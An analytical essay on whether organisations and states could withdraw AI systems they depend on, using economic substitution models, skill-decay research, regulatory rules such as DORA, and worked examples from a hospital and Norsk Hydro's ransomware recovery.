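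The software around a stored model can stop working, even though the model itself does not lose its skill through lack of practice as a pilot does. When Runway deleted the Stable Diffusion page, some programs failed because they looked up the model's settings there. Dhruv Nair told users of Diffusers, a library for running image models, that the affected method should still work if they had saved a copy of the whole page. An organisation that wants an open-weight fallback should therefore keep everything needed to run the model and test it offline.

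### The gap between open and closed models

An open-weight fallback is usually a few months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when publicly available closed models first matched the leading open models' scores on a broad index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a different index and found that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026. The true gap may be larger, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

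The gap also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay in cyber capabilities in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had put that delay at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model in one biological risk test in 2025. A gap of several months on a general index may therefore give little reassurance about a particular danger.

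The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. If each new open model is *g* months behind at release and the next comes *I* months later, the average gap is

*g* + *I*/2.

With a three-month gap at release and a new model every six months, the average gap is six months. Moonshot expects its interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. With a one-year interval, the average gap would be nine months, even if the gap at release stayed the same. In practice, releases from several developers and smaller updates between major ones keep the average lower. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* also suggests the gap could widen to nine months.

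This matters little to a benefits office if the open model can already decide its claims, because the work does not get harder when a better model comes out. It matters more to a company defending itself against cyberattacks, since its attackers may be using the newest models.

In November 2025, three years after Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, Hugging Face still counted 2.36 million monthly downloads on the volunteers' page. That was 37% fewer than in April, and ZXC172 describes the model as several major generations out of date in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, an archive copy. This gives some support to those who argue that a failed recall stops mattering once better models appear.

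An old model also keeps the capabilities it had when it was new. A voice model that can fool a bank's telephone security today will still be able to fool it in ten years if the bank keeps the same checks. The bank can protect itself against every copy of the model, including those nobody can find, by no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity.

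## How to tell costly withdrawal from impossible withdrawal

Claims that a withdrawal is impossible are sometimes true. Nobody can delete every copy of Stable Diffusion, and today's farmland could not feed everyone without synthetic nitrogen. But German business leaders said in 2022 that their economy could not survive without Russian gas, and they were wrong. Officials who believe a false claim of this kind may leave a dangerous system running, while dismissing a true one may repeat the mistake of Sri Lanka's government, which banned synthetic fertilizer imports in 2021.

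### The cases compared

Few researchers have measured a tolerable outage, so most entries in that column are judgements based on how people coped.

| Case | What was lost or missing | Restoration time | Tolerable outage | Who kept or rebuilt the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Practice without automation | Probably weeks for handling, longer for navigation | Seconds in flight | Regulators and airlines |
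| GPS | Loran-C in the United States | More than a decade without a national replacement | None for some navigators, up to a month for the best clocks | The FAA, for aircraft only |
| Copper phone lines | Phones that work in a power cut | A new network, once the cable has gone | Minutes in an emergency | Phone companies, with batteries |
| Nuclear plants | Working reactors | Nearly four years so far at Palisades | Years, using other power stations | Holtec, with public money; nobody in Germany |
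| Fogbank | Experts and a complete recipe | About eight years | At least eight years | The US government's weapons agency |
| Sri Lankan rice | Enough organic nitrogen | Years, and then only for part of the crop | Weeks before sowing, months afterwards | Nobody; the government lifted the ban |
| Finnish accountants | Knowledge of fixed assets | About two years to clear improvement | Work continued, with errors | The accountants and the program's maker |
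| Endoscopists | Possibly some skill at spotting growths | Unknown, perhaps weeks | No interruption, since doctors can work without AI | The doctors, through daily practice |
| British submarines | Experienced designers and builders | Nearly five years' delay | Years | The shipyard, with American help |
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | One chatbot | Almost none, because other tools were available | At least four weeks | Rival suppliers |
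| The Pentagon and Claude | An approved substitute | Seven months to switch vendors | Unknown, because use continued | Rival suppliers and Palantir |
| Open-weight models | Control of the copies | Never | Does not apply | Nobody |

The United States could wait eight years for Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, but even a few weeks of retraining would be too slow for a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected. Whether withdrawal is possible or safe therefore depends on how long restoration takes compared with how long people can manage without the capability.

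Fallbacks mostly survived where a regulator required them or where people elsewhere still used the skill, as when American submarine builders helped the shipyard at Barrow. The rows on AI are less informative because none describes an organisation that gave up all AI after depending on it for years.

### Three tests and a separate category

Withdrawal is impossible, rather than costly, if at least one of three conditions holds. One is that no substitute can meet a vital need. This is true of synthetic nitrogen for the world as a whole, because between a third and a half of all people depend on it for food. It was not true for Sri Lanka alone, which could import rice, although its fertilizer ban still did great damage. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on how many people would lose the system at once. Worse substitutes also count, since a slow or expensive service may still keep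 people alive.

None of the AI systems in the table clearly meets this condition, because people did the same tasks without AI a few years ago. A system could come to meet it if the amount of work grows beyond what people can handle, as it did in farming.

Another condition for impossible withdrawal is that restoring the fallback takes longer than people can go without the service. Whether this condition is met depends on the notice period. The housing benefit office could not permanently withdraw its system without notice, but it could with six months' notice.

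The remaining condition is that nobody controls all the copies of a model, as with open-weight models. This makes it impossible to stop every user, but not to withdraw the model from a particular bank or benefits office.

Political unwillingness is a separate category. Germany's parliament could repeal the law that closed the country's nuclear plants, and some Pentagon staff delayed replacing Claude because they expected a settlement. In both cases, people who could act chose not to. They may have had good reasons, since the drawbacks of a possible withdrawal can still outweigh its benefits. But when an official calls an unwelcome choice impossible, nobody has to compare its drawbacks with those of leaving the system in place. Delay can also make the choice truly impossible, as when workers dismantle a reactor while politicians argue about it.

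### Why spending understates the loss

A natural way to estimate the cost of losing a system is to look at how much people spend on it. The economist Charles Hulten proved a theorem in 1978 that seems to justify this. In an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity, *A*, changes total output, *Y*, in proportion to that producer's sales as a share of GDP, *λ*:

Δ log *Y* = *λ* × Δ log *A*.

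This is because the price of a good in such an economy equals the value of one more unit of it. A country's least valuable use of electricity might be lighting an advertising sign, while more valuable uses keep its hospitals open. The price reflects only the least valuable use, so it is a poor guide to how much harm losing most of the supply would do.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, illustrate the problem with Walmart and electricity production, which each have sales of roughly 4% of American GDP. Hulten's theorem implies that equal shocks to the two would do equal damage, although losing much of the electricity supply would plainly be worse. Their correction adds half the change in the producer's share:

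Δ log *Y* ≈ (*λ* + ½Δ*λ*) × Δ log *A*.

When something that buyers cannot easily replace becomes scarce, its price rises sharply and so does its share of spending. The increase in that share therefore indicates how hard it is to replace. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, accounting for this increase raises the estimated loss from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

The size of the loss depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily other inputs can take the place of the one that is lost. At zero they cannot replace it at all. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, use a standard formula to show its effect. Write *α* for the input's normal share of spending and *g* for the fraction of it that remains. If the supply of everything else stays the same, output as a fraction of its normal level is

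*Y* = [*αg*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + 1 − *α*]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

When *σ* is exactly 1, this becomes *Y* = *g*^*α*.

Suppose an economy spends 2% of its income on an input and loses 90% of it. If the elasticity is 1, output is 0.1^0.02, or about 0.955 of normal, a fall of 4.5%. Hulten's theorem gives the same answer. If the elasticity is 0.5, output is

1 / (0.02/0.1 + 0.98) ≈ 0.847,

a fall of about 15%. The share of spending is 2% in both cases, but the loss is more than three times as large in the second.

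The next table applies the formula to a smaller cut as well, keeping the share at 2%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Fall in output if 20% of the input is lost | Fall in output if 90% is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 88% |
| 0 | 20% | 90% |

Even a little substitution prevents most of the damage from a 20% cut, but with a 90% cut, an elasticity of substitution of 0.2 is hardly better than none. An organisation that copes well when its AI system slows down for a week has therefore learned little about whether it could cope with losing the system completely.

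The formula does not work for a total loss. With any elasticity of 1 or less, it gives an output of zero, which is absurd for an AI system that the economy did without a few years ago. For a full withdrawal, it makes more sense to treat the service itself as the input. If the benefits office's caseworkers can decide 40% of claims by hand, the office loses 60% of its decisions.

Spending can be an especially misleading measure of dependence on AI, because a system that does the work of many people may cost very little. A benefits office might spend 2% of its budget on software that decides nearly every claim.

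### How a fallback and longer notice help

Fallback capacity raises the elasticity because it gives an organisation something to use in place of the AI. If the office's caseworkers are still practised at deciding claims, its managers can replace lost AI decisions by paying them to work more hours. Extra hours achieve little if nobody remembers how to decide a claim. In the worked example, a fallback good enough to raise the elasticity from 0.5 to 1 would cut the loss from 15% to 4.5%.

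Longer notice has a similar effect. Elasticities tend to rise over time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. Moll and colleagues give the example of a gas-fired glass furnace. Its owner probably could not convert it to oil overnight but could within months, and at least one German company did.

This is the same benefit that notice brings when an analyst compares restoration time with tolerable outage. An analyst who has already used a higher elasticity to account for retraining during the notice period should not also subtract that retraining from the length of the outage.

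### The German gas debate

In early 2022 Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia and had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. On 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists published a forecast of what would happen if Russian energy imports stopped. They expected German output over the following year to be 1% to 3% lower than it would otherwise have been. Their model covered thirty sectors and forty countries and allowed for shortages spreading from one industry to the next.

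Industry leaders predicted a catastrophe if Germany stopped buying Russian gas. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Two studies, one for a trade union federation and the other for a business association, predicted that output would fall by about 12%. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that did not work. The German government decided to keep buying the gas.

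Russia cut gas deliveries to Germany through the main pipeline in June 2022 and ended them on 31 August. From July 2022 to March 2023, Germany used about 20% less gas than the average for the same months of the previous three years, and industry used 26% less. GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022, despite shrinking by 0.4% in the last quarter, and then stagnated. Output fell by almost 20% in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, but only slightly in the rest of industry. BASF made less ammonia in Germany and covered the shortfall with ammonia from its plants abroad and from other suppliers.

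Moll and colleagues think industry leaders may have been right about individual factories but wrong about the economy. A factory that cannot make ammonia without gas may be able to buy ammonia, and its customers may be able to buy from someone else. Even if no single firm can replace an input, the economy can partly replace it by shifting production between firms. Similarly, each department head in a government could truthfully say that their department cannot work without its AI system, even though the government as a whole could cope by moving staff between departments and postponing less urgent work.

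The companies also had a commercial interest in continuing to buy cheap Russian gas, and the extreme forecasts could help them even without convincing anyone. A senior official in the chancellor's office said nobody could ever determine whether the effect would be 2% or 10%, so the government was taking a middle course. A company that sells or depends on an AI system could benefit from the same kind of uncertainty.

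Baqaee and Farhi's correction provides a check on such forecasts. If a 30% cut in gas imports reduced national spending by 12%, gas would have to account for roughly 70% of that spending. Its share actually rose from about 1% to about 4%, which implies a loss of only about 1%. The correction is unreliable for changes as large as the pessimists expected, and their studies included effects that it omits. Even so, a forecast that implies such a high gas price needs a good explanation.

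Moll and colleagues were assessing a forecast that two of them had helped to write, and some of its success is open to question. They compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. James Hamilton, an economist who commented on their paper, objected that the formula assumes all workers and machines stay in use, which rules out a recession. He agreed that the assumption mattered little in Germany in 2022. It could matter more if an AI system stopped and left everyone who relies on its output with nothing to do.

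The forecasters also expected power stations to use 45% less gas, but they used only 2% less. Several fallbacks that would normally have helped were unavailable at the same time. French nuclear plants were shut down for repairs, drought had reduced hydroelectric power, and Germany had closed three of its reactors at the end of 2021.

Moll and colleagues calculated that Germany would have had enough gas for the winter of 2022–23 even if Russian imports had stopped on 1 April 2022. Germany's storage was about 65% full in spring 2023, and the Russian gas it imported between April and August 2022 amounted to about 40% of storage capacity. Without those imports, and with the same gas use, storage would still have been about 25% full. This calculation counters the skeptics' best remaining argument, which is that Germany got through the winter because it had stored that gas. The winter was not unusually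 warm either, and mild weather explains less than 13% of the gas saved in 2022. An earlier cut-off could still have cost more, because it would probably have raised prices sooner.

The case is better evidence about changing suppliers than about giving up an input. The lost Russian gas equalled 41% of Germany's normal use. Extra gas from Norway, the United States and other countries replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points, so most of the adjustment was a change of vendor, like the Pentagon's, and Germany never had to run its economy without gas.

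### Models in which skill does not return

Some researchers argue that AI could push human skill past a threshold from which it cannot recover. If they are right, a withdrawal that looks merely costly today could become impossible without any further change in the technology. The most detailed model comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, a preprint by three electrical engineers. It follows average human skill, *H*, and the share of tasks people hand to AI, *D*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In slightly simplified notation, the equations are

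d*H*/d*t* = *a*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *D*(1 − *D*)[*γ*(*K* − *H*) + *δD*].

In the first equation, people learn at rate *a* on the tasks they still do and forget at rate *b* on the tasks they hand over. They learn slowly when they have little skill, but the small number *ε* lets a complete beginner start learning. In the second equation, people hand over more work when the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own skill (with strength *γ*) and when others hand over work too (with strength *δ*). People who delegate become less skilled, which can lead them to delegate even more.

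Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with these rules. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while the AI's ability was below 0.80, but it fell to 0.59 when the AI's ability was 0.85 and to 0.16 when it was 0.90. They therefore put the threshold at about 0.85. They estimate from exam and coding benchmarks that GPT-4 reached 0.86 in 2023 and that later models are well above the threshold.

The threshold may depend largely on how the simulation begins. The simulated people start with an average skill of about 0.8 and have a reason to delegate as soon as the AI is better than they are, so it is not surprising that trouble starts when the AI's ability is slightly above 0.8. Varying the rates of learning, forgetting and adoption moved the threshold only between about 0.82 and 0.92, but the team does not report moving it by changing the starting skill. The equations without random variation have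 no threshold at 0.85. In them, a population of full experts who delegate nothing would stay that way as long as the AI's ability was below 1.

The data provide little evidence about the threshold. For each of four fields, the team chose a forgetting rate to match a single observed decline, so the equation was bound to fit. One decline was the 17% lower exam scores of the Turkish pupils who had used a chatbot, but they had probably failed to learn the mathematics rather than forgotten it. Another was the 21% fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists, which came from a study with no comparison group. In a third field, 38% of pilots failed certain tasks, and the team treated this as a 38% loss of skill.

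A larger test used 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fitted them well with only three adjustable numbers. But the team used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, and many other things affected schools in those years, including the pandemic. A good fit to gradual changes in test scores also cannot show whether skill collapses at a threshold or returns after people lose the technology.

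The claim that recovery would take centuries depends on a mistake. The paper puts the time to regain half of full skill, starting from none and with no AI, at about 2,000 units of time. That figure matches 1/(*aε*) with the paper's values of 0.05 and 0.01, which treats learning as if it stayed at its slowest speed. In the first equation, learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving it with *D* = 0 gives

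ln(0.51 / (0.01 × 0.5)) / (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 units.

Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units. The model contains a trap, but only while people keep delegating everything. An order to withdraw the AI would force them to practise, which would start the recovery.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their estimates of how fast skill declines but not the existence of a threshold, which they call a hypothesis. The cases in the table suggest that recovery is slow but possible. The Finnish accountants were clearly improving after two years, and the United States made Fogbank again after losing nearly all its experts. Neither case rules out a threshold, because the accountants still had some knowledge and the weapons agency had some records. A point of no return is more plausible when nobody is left to teach the skill and the equipment is gone.

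Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a similar threshold for governments that rely on very advanced AI. Each crisis diverts experts and money from long-term work until the government has too little capacity left to challenge the AI's decisions. In Sahoo's simulations this takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards, but the paper offers no observations to support those figures. Sahoo accepts that an institution could in theory rebuild its expertise but argues that it would not choose to spend the money. A legislature could overcome that unwillingness by setting the money aside.

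## How to measure withdrawability in a firm, a sector and a state

A legislature that wanted to pay for fallback capacity would first have to find out which services lack it. The basic measurement compares each service's restoration time with its tolerable outage, for a given notice period, and ordinary performance statistics don't show either one.

### Finding the two figures

How much outage is tolerable depends on the harm to the people who use a service, so an organisation should start with them and not with its software. British financial regulators already require firms to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. A firm must then map the resources behind each service and show that it could stay within its impact tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario (Shelby, 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*).

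A hospital could base its limit on how quickly an untreated tumour grows, and the housing benefit office on how soon landlords begin evictions. Managers have a reason to choose a generous limit, because it makes a weak fallback look adequate, so patients and claimants should have a say too.

A limit on outage time alone misses some failures. In Shelby's example, a lending model becomes less accurate as the lender takes on a new kind of customer. The model still scores every application on time, so nobody records an outage. Shelby proposes that firms also decide in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they count it as failed. The time a firm takes to notice the fault then counts towards the tolerable outage. If customers can bear wrong decisions for fourteen days and the lender needs ten days to notice them, its staff have four days to take over.

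To estimate restoration time, an organisation can test how much work its staff can do without AI today, then time the steps that would close the gap, for instance by retraining two people or asking an agency how soon it could send temporary staff. A target is a poor substitute for these tests. A European Union (2024) implementing regulation requires financial firms to report a "recovery time objective", in hours, for functions that rely on outside technology suppliers. This figure is the firm's target, and a firm that has set none enters zero, so an analyst who averaged the figures would count those firms as the fastest to recover.

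### An invented hospital department

Suppose a hospital's radiology department has 300 new scans to report on each day. (All the numbers here are invented.) Twelve radiologists are on duty, and with an AI system that drafts the reports, they can finish 30 each, or 360 in total. A test shows that only eight of them can still report to an acceptable standard without AI, at 20 scans a day each. If the system disappeared without notice, the department could report on 160 scans a day, and the backlog would grow by 140 a day.

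The hospital has decided that no patient should wait more than seven days for a report. Write *a* for the scans that arrive each day, *m* for the number the staff can report by hand, and *W* for the longest acceptable wait. If the radiologists take scans in order of arrival, the oldest unreported scan after *d* days without AI has waited *d*(1 − *m*/*a*) days. The wait reaches the limit when

*d* = *W* / (1 − *m*/*a*).

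Here that is 7 / (1 − 160/300), or 15 days, which is the department's tolerable outage.

The four radiologists who are out of practice need ten days of retraining. Once they return, twelve radiologists working by hand could read 240 scans a day, still 60 short of a workload that grew while the department used AI. The department would need three more radiologists from an agency, who could start after 21 days.

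| Response | Scans reported a day | When the longest wait reaches seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Eight radiologists work by hand | 160 | After 15 days |
| The same eight report 60 urgent scans first | 160 | After 12 days, for other patients |
| Four more return after 10 days | 160, then 240 | After about 22 days |
| Three temporary radiologists also join after 21 days | 160, then 240, then 300 | Never |

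The department would narrowly get through the outage, even though full restoration takes 21 days and the tolerable outage is 15, because the four returning radiologists slow the growth of the backlog and postpone the limit by nearly a week. When a fallback recovers in stages, the department has to recalculate the limit at each stage.

### What the indicators detect

The department cannot test everyone every week, so between tests it needs cheaper signs of trouble.

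| Indicator | What it detects | How early | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed drills without AI | Speed and accuracy of unaided work | Now, or earlier if repeated drills show a decline | Managers choose easy cases or their best staff |
| Share of staff who have recently worked unaided | Likely skill decay | Months or years ahead | Practice on unusual cases may not preserve speed on ordinary ones |
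| Surviving equipment and records | Missing tools and out-of-date manuals | As soon as someone discards them | Old equipment may be present but broken |
| Junior intake | A future shortage of experts | A decade or more ahead | Hiring also follows the economy, and trainees may never learn to work unaided |
| Number of substitute suppliers | Difficulty of a vendor switch | Before a supplier fails | Several suppliers may rely on the same model |
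| Estimated outage cost over time | When harm becomes intolerable | Before a failure, if the estimate is sound | Owners may exaggerate the cost or trust backups that do not work |

Only the drill, in which staff work without AI, measures the fallback directly. The number of juniors hired gives the earliest warning of lost capacity, but it doesn't show whether current staff could cope. The number of substitute suppliers is the easiest to count and the most likely to mislead. A bank with five AI suppliers is well prepared for one of them going bankrupt, but if its staff have no practice working without AI, it is unprepared for an order that covers all five.

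Outage costs should become easier to estimate as incidents accumulate. European financial authorities recorded 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and nearly a third began with a failure at an outside company, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*. But the cost figures are not yet reliable. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the authorities had particular trouble with the quality of the cost data, and about 15% of the incidents had no final report in time for the analysis.

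### Running a drill

In a useful drill, some of the staff handle ordinary cases, chosen at random, without the AI, and the organisation records both their speed and their mistakes. The radiology department could test all twelve of its staff within nine months by having a different four work unaided for one day each quarter. If each of the four managed 20 scans instead of 30, the department would report 40 fewer scans that day. No backlog would form, because the department can normally report 60 more scans a day than arrive. Switching off the AI for the whole department for a day would leave 140 scans unreported, which would take a little over two days to clear.

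The AI system can make the drill safer by checking the unaided reports before they go out. A second radiologist should settle any disagreement, because the AI may be wrong.

Staff who know the date of a drill can prepare for it, so an announced drill is a better test of phased withdrawal than of sudden withdrawal. A short drill will also miss annual work. The Finnish accountants could have passed a one-day test in spring without revealing that they no longer knew how to carry forward the depreciation differences. A few drills should therefore use old cases from the busiest or most unusual weeks of the year.

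Drill results can change the estimate. If the eight radiologists believed they could report 20 scans a day but managed only 16 in a drill, the department would reach its limit after about 12 days instead of 15.

### Norsk Hydro's return to manual work

On 19 March 2019, attackers locked the files on thousands of computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company refused to pay a ransom and shut down its network. Hydro lost ordinary business software rather than AI, but the loss came without notice, reached most of the company and lasted for weeks, so it tested the company's fallback capacity more severely than a planned drill would.

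Four of the five business areas produced at close to normal levels but needed "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures", according to Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019). The fifth, Extruded Solutions, which shapes aluminium into products such as building parts, was running at about half capacity two days after the attack, according to a company notice on finanzen.at. The table shows its recovery, based on later notices from Hydro (2019), Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* and finanzen.at.

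| Date | Output of the three main units | Output of Building Systems, the fourth unit |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 70–80% of normal | Almost none |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 5 April | About 90% | About 75% |

Most factories could keep going at first because the production machinery did not run directly on the company's shared computer platform. But they soon lacked information because they had lost their customer lists and order books. The Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* describes a plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, where the sales manager distrusted the computers and printed all the orders every Monday. That plant operated almost as usual, while staff elsewhere searched wastepaper baskets for printouts. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that another plant printed its order forms using old computers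 from a storeroom, and salespeople carried the forms to the workers.

Hydro had automated some machines so thoroughly that nobody in the workforce had ever run them by hand. Retired employees came back to help. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, adds that they knew the old paper system. A survey of current staff would have found no fallback for those machines, although the pensioners still provided one. An organisation can cheaply keep a list of retired staff who are willing to return, but it will lose this reserve as they age. Halvor Molland, a Hydro executive, thought newspapers exaggerated in saying that pensioners had saved the company, but he concluded that Hydro had removed too many manual controls and should put some back.

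The company had practised for a cyberattack, which helped it mobilise quickly, but Molland told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that it had not imagined one on this scale. The company's hydropower stations were unaffected because Norwegian emergency rules required their systems to be separate from its main platform.

Output alone overstates the recovery. Production was near normal on 5 April, but reporting, billing and invoicing still lagged, according to Claims Journal (2019), and Hydro postponed its full quarterly results to June. TIME reports that the company tracked production and finances on paper for about three weeks, until staff regained partial access to computers. Molland said most of the group went without normal computing for six to eight weeks. Engineers were restoring computers throughout, so the rise in output reflects their work as well as the skill of people working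 by hand.

Hydro estimated its loss at 300 to 350 million kroner in the first week and 400 to 450 million by the end of March, and later put the total at around 800 million. The first week therefore accounted for about two-fifths of the total, and the daily loss fell as the factories recovered. A falling daily cost can help show that an organisation is rebuilding its fallback, while a rising one can help show that it is using up a reserve, such as the backup clocks in the American GPS estimates.

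### What regulators already require

The European Union's financial-resilience law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), has applied since January 2025. A bank or insurer that relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function must have an exit plan, and must document it, review it and test it "sufficiently". The plan must show how the firm would move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house. The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running. In effect, DORA makes a sudden withdrawal a phased one, at least when the supplier can cooperate.

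The register that firms keep under DORA already covers several of the indicators. Each firm grades its supplier on a four-point scale from "not substitutable" to "easily substitutable". It also reports how hard it would be to bring the service in-house, how badly losing the service would affect the firm, and whether it has identified an alternative supplier.

These rules mostly measure how ready a firm is to switch vendors. A bank could satisfy the exit requirement by moving to another AI company, or by running an open-weight model on its own computers, even if none of its staff could do the work without AI. DORA separately requires contingency measures to keep the business running, but these need not include manual work.

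The register records whether an exit plan exists, but not whether the plan worked when the firm last tested it, so a correctly completed register could still list a plan that would fail. The data have also been unreliable. In a 2024 trial involving almost 1,000 firms, only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data-quality checks, according to CMS's *EBA/EIOPA/ESMA* (2024). Half of the others failed fewer than five checks, so many of the errors may have been easy to fix.

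Shelby proposes sorting AI systems by how critical they are and how easily the firm could manage without them. A system is "substitutable" if another model could replace it, "degradable" if the firm could fall back on a manual process or simpler software, and "irreducible" if it has no workable fallback.

| Tier | Type of system | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a substitute |
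| 2 | Critical, but degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Less critical and irreducible | Watch for the system spreading into critical work |
| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

Under the scheme, a system's tier can change. A customer-service assistant belongs in Tier 2 while the firm keeps enough trained people in its call centre, and moves towards Tier 1 as the firm lets them go. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control", and calls a manual process that has withered away a "fictional" fallback.

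But Tier 2 includes both systems that only another AI model could replace and systems that people could replace. If a regulator suspended all similar models, only the second kind would still have a fallback, so firms should record the two separately. Shelby also acknowledges that the categories are qualitative and suggests adding a score for the time and effort that substitution would take. Restoration time in days would be a good measure for this.

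### Why a sector can fail when every firm's plan is sound

Suppose ten hospitals like the one in the example lose the same AI system on the same day. Each plans to hire three temporary radiologists from the same agency, which has only twelve. Four hospitals get their extra staff. In the other six, waits pass the seven-day limit after about 22 days, although each hospital's plan would have worked if only that hospital had lost the system.

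To check whether firms' fallback plans could all work at once, a regulator can add up the help they assume and compare the total with what exists. It should also find out where people still practise the work without AI. A call centre that has dismissed its human agents can hire people who stayed in practice at its competitors, but if all the competitors have dismissed their agents too, the sector has to train people from the beginning.

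Dependence on shared suppliers is similarly hard for one firm to see. The EU register lists subcontractors as well as direct suppliers, so a supervisor can discover that two apparently independent products rely on the same company. European authorities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical to the financial sector in 2025, according to Finance Magnates' *EU Regulators Advance Third-Party ICT Oversight Under DORA and Reiterate Crypto Warnings*. The British Treasury can make similar designations. Shelby reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified reliance on a few AI suppliers as a possible risk to the whole financial system, and that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors such risks, reached similar conclusions. These efforts focus on suppliers, so they would not reveal that every bank had lost the staff who could assess a loan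 by hand.

### The limits of a state's control

Besides changing laws and deadlines, a state can move staff between public services or pay for training that no single employer would fund. But it may have little control over a foreign supplier. Under DORA, financial firms may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary there within a year of being designated critical. If a supplier withholds information, European supervisors can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. They can inspect its premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign authority does not object.

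These powers also cannot guarantee continued service. A European bank's contractual right to a transition period would probably not have helped during the Fable 5 suspension, because Anthropic had to obey the American order. A state should therefore record which governments could cut off each vital service, and assume it would get no notice where a foreign order could override the contract. It should also test several sectors together, since they may depend on the same temporary staff and second supplier.

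### Which fallbacks are worth keeping

Drills and spare staff cost money every year, and the withdrawal they prepare for may never happen. If an organisation could rebuild a fallback well within the longest outage it can tolerate, it gains little from constantly practising that fallback. It can instead store the manual and equipment, and occasionally check that its estimate of restoration time is still right.

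If restoration would take too long, the organisation may need to protect only part of the service. The radiology department receives 60 urgent scans a day, which three practised radiologists could report by hand. Keeping five or six in practice would allow for illness and holidays and cost far less than preparing for all 300 scans. The American aviation regulator made a similar choice with its radio beacons. The hospital would have to accept longer waits for other patients, and should decide this before the AI fails, with advice from doctors who know which delays are dangerous.

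Some fallbacks are not worth keeping. Preserving the equipment for developing X-ray film would benefit few people, because the department's digital images do not depend on the AI system that drafts the reports. A fallback may also be more dangerous than pausing the service, for example if the only people available to read scans without the AI would miss most tumours. In that case, the department should plan to send urgent patients elsewhere and postpone the rest. It should also check that the receiving hospital does not depend on the same system.
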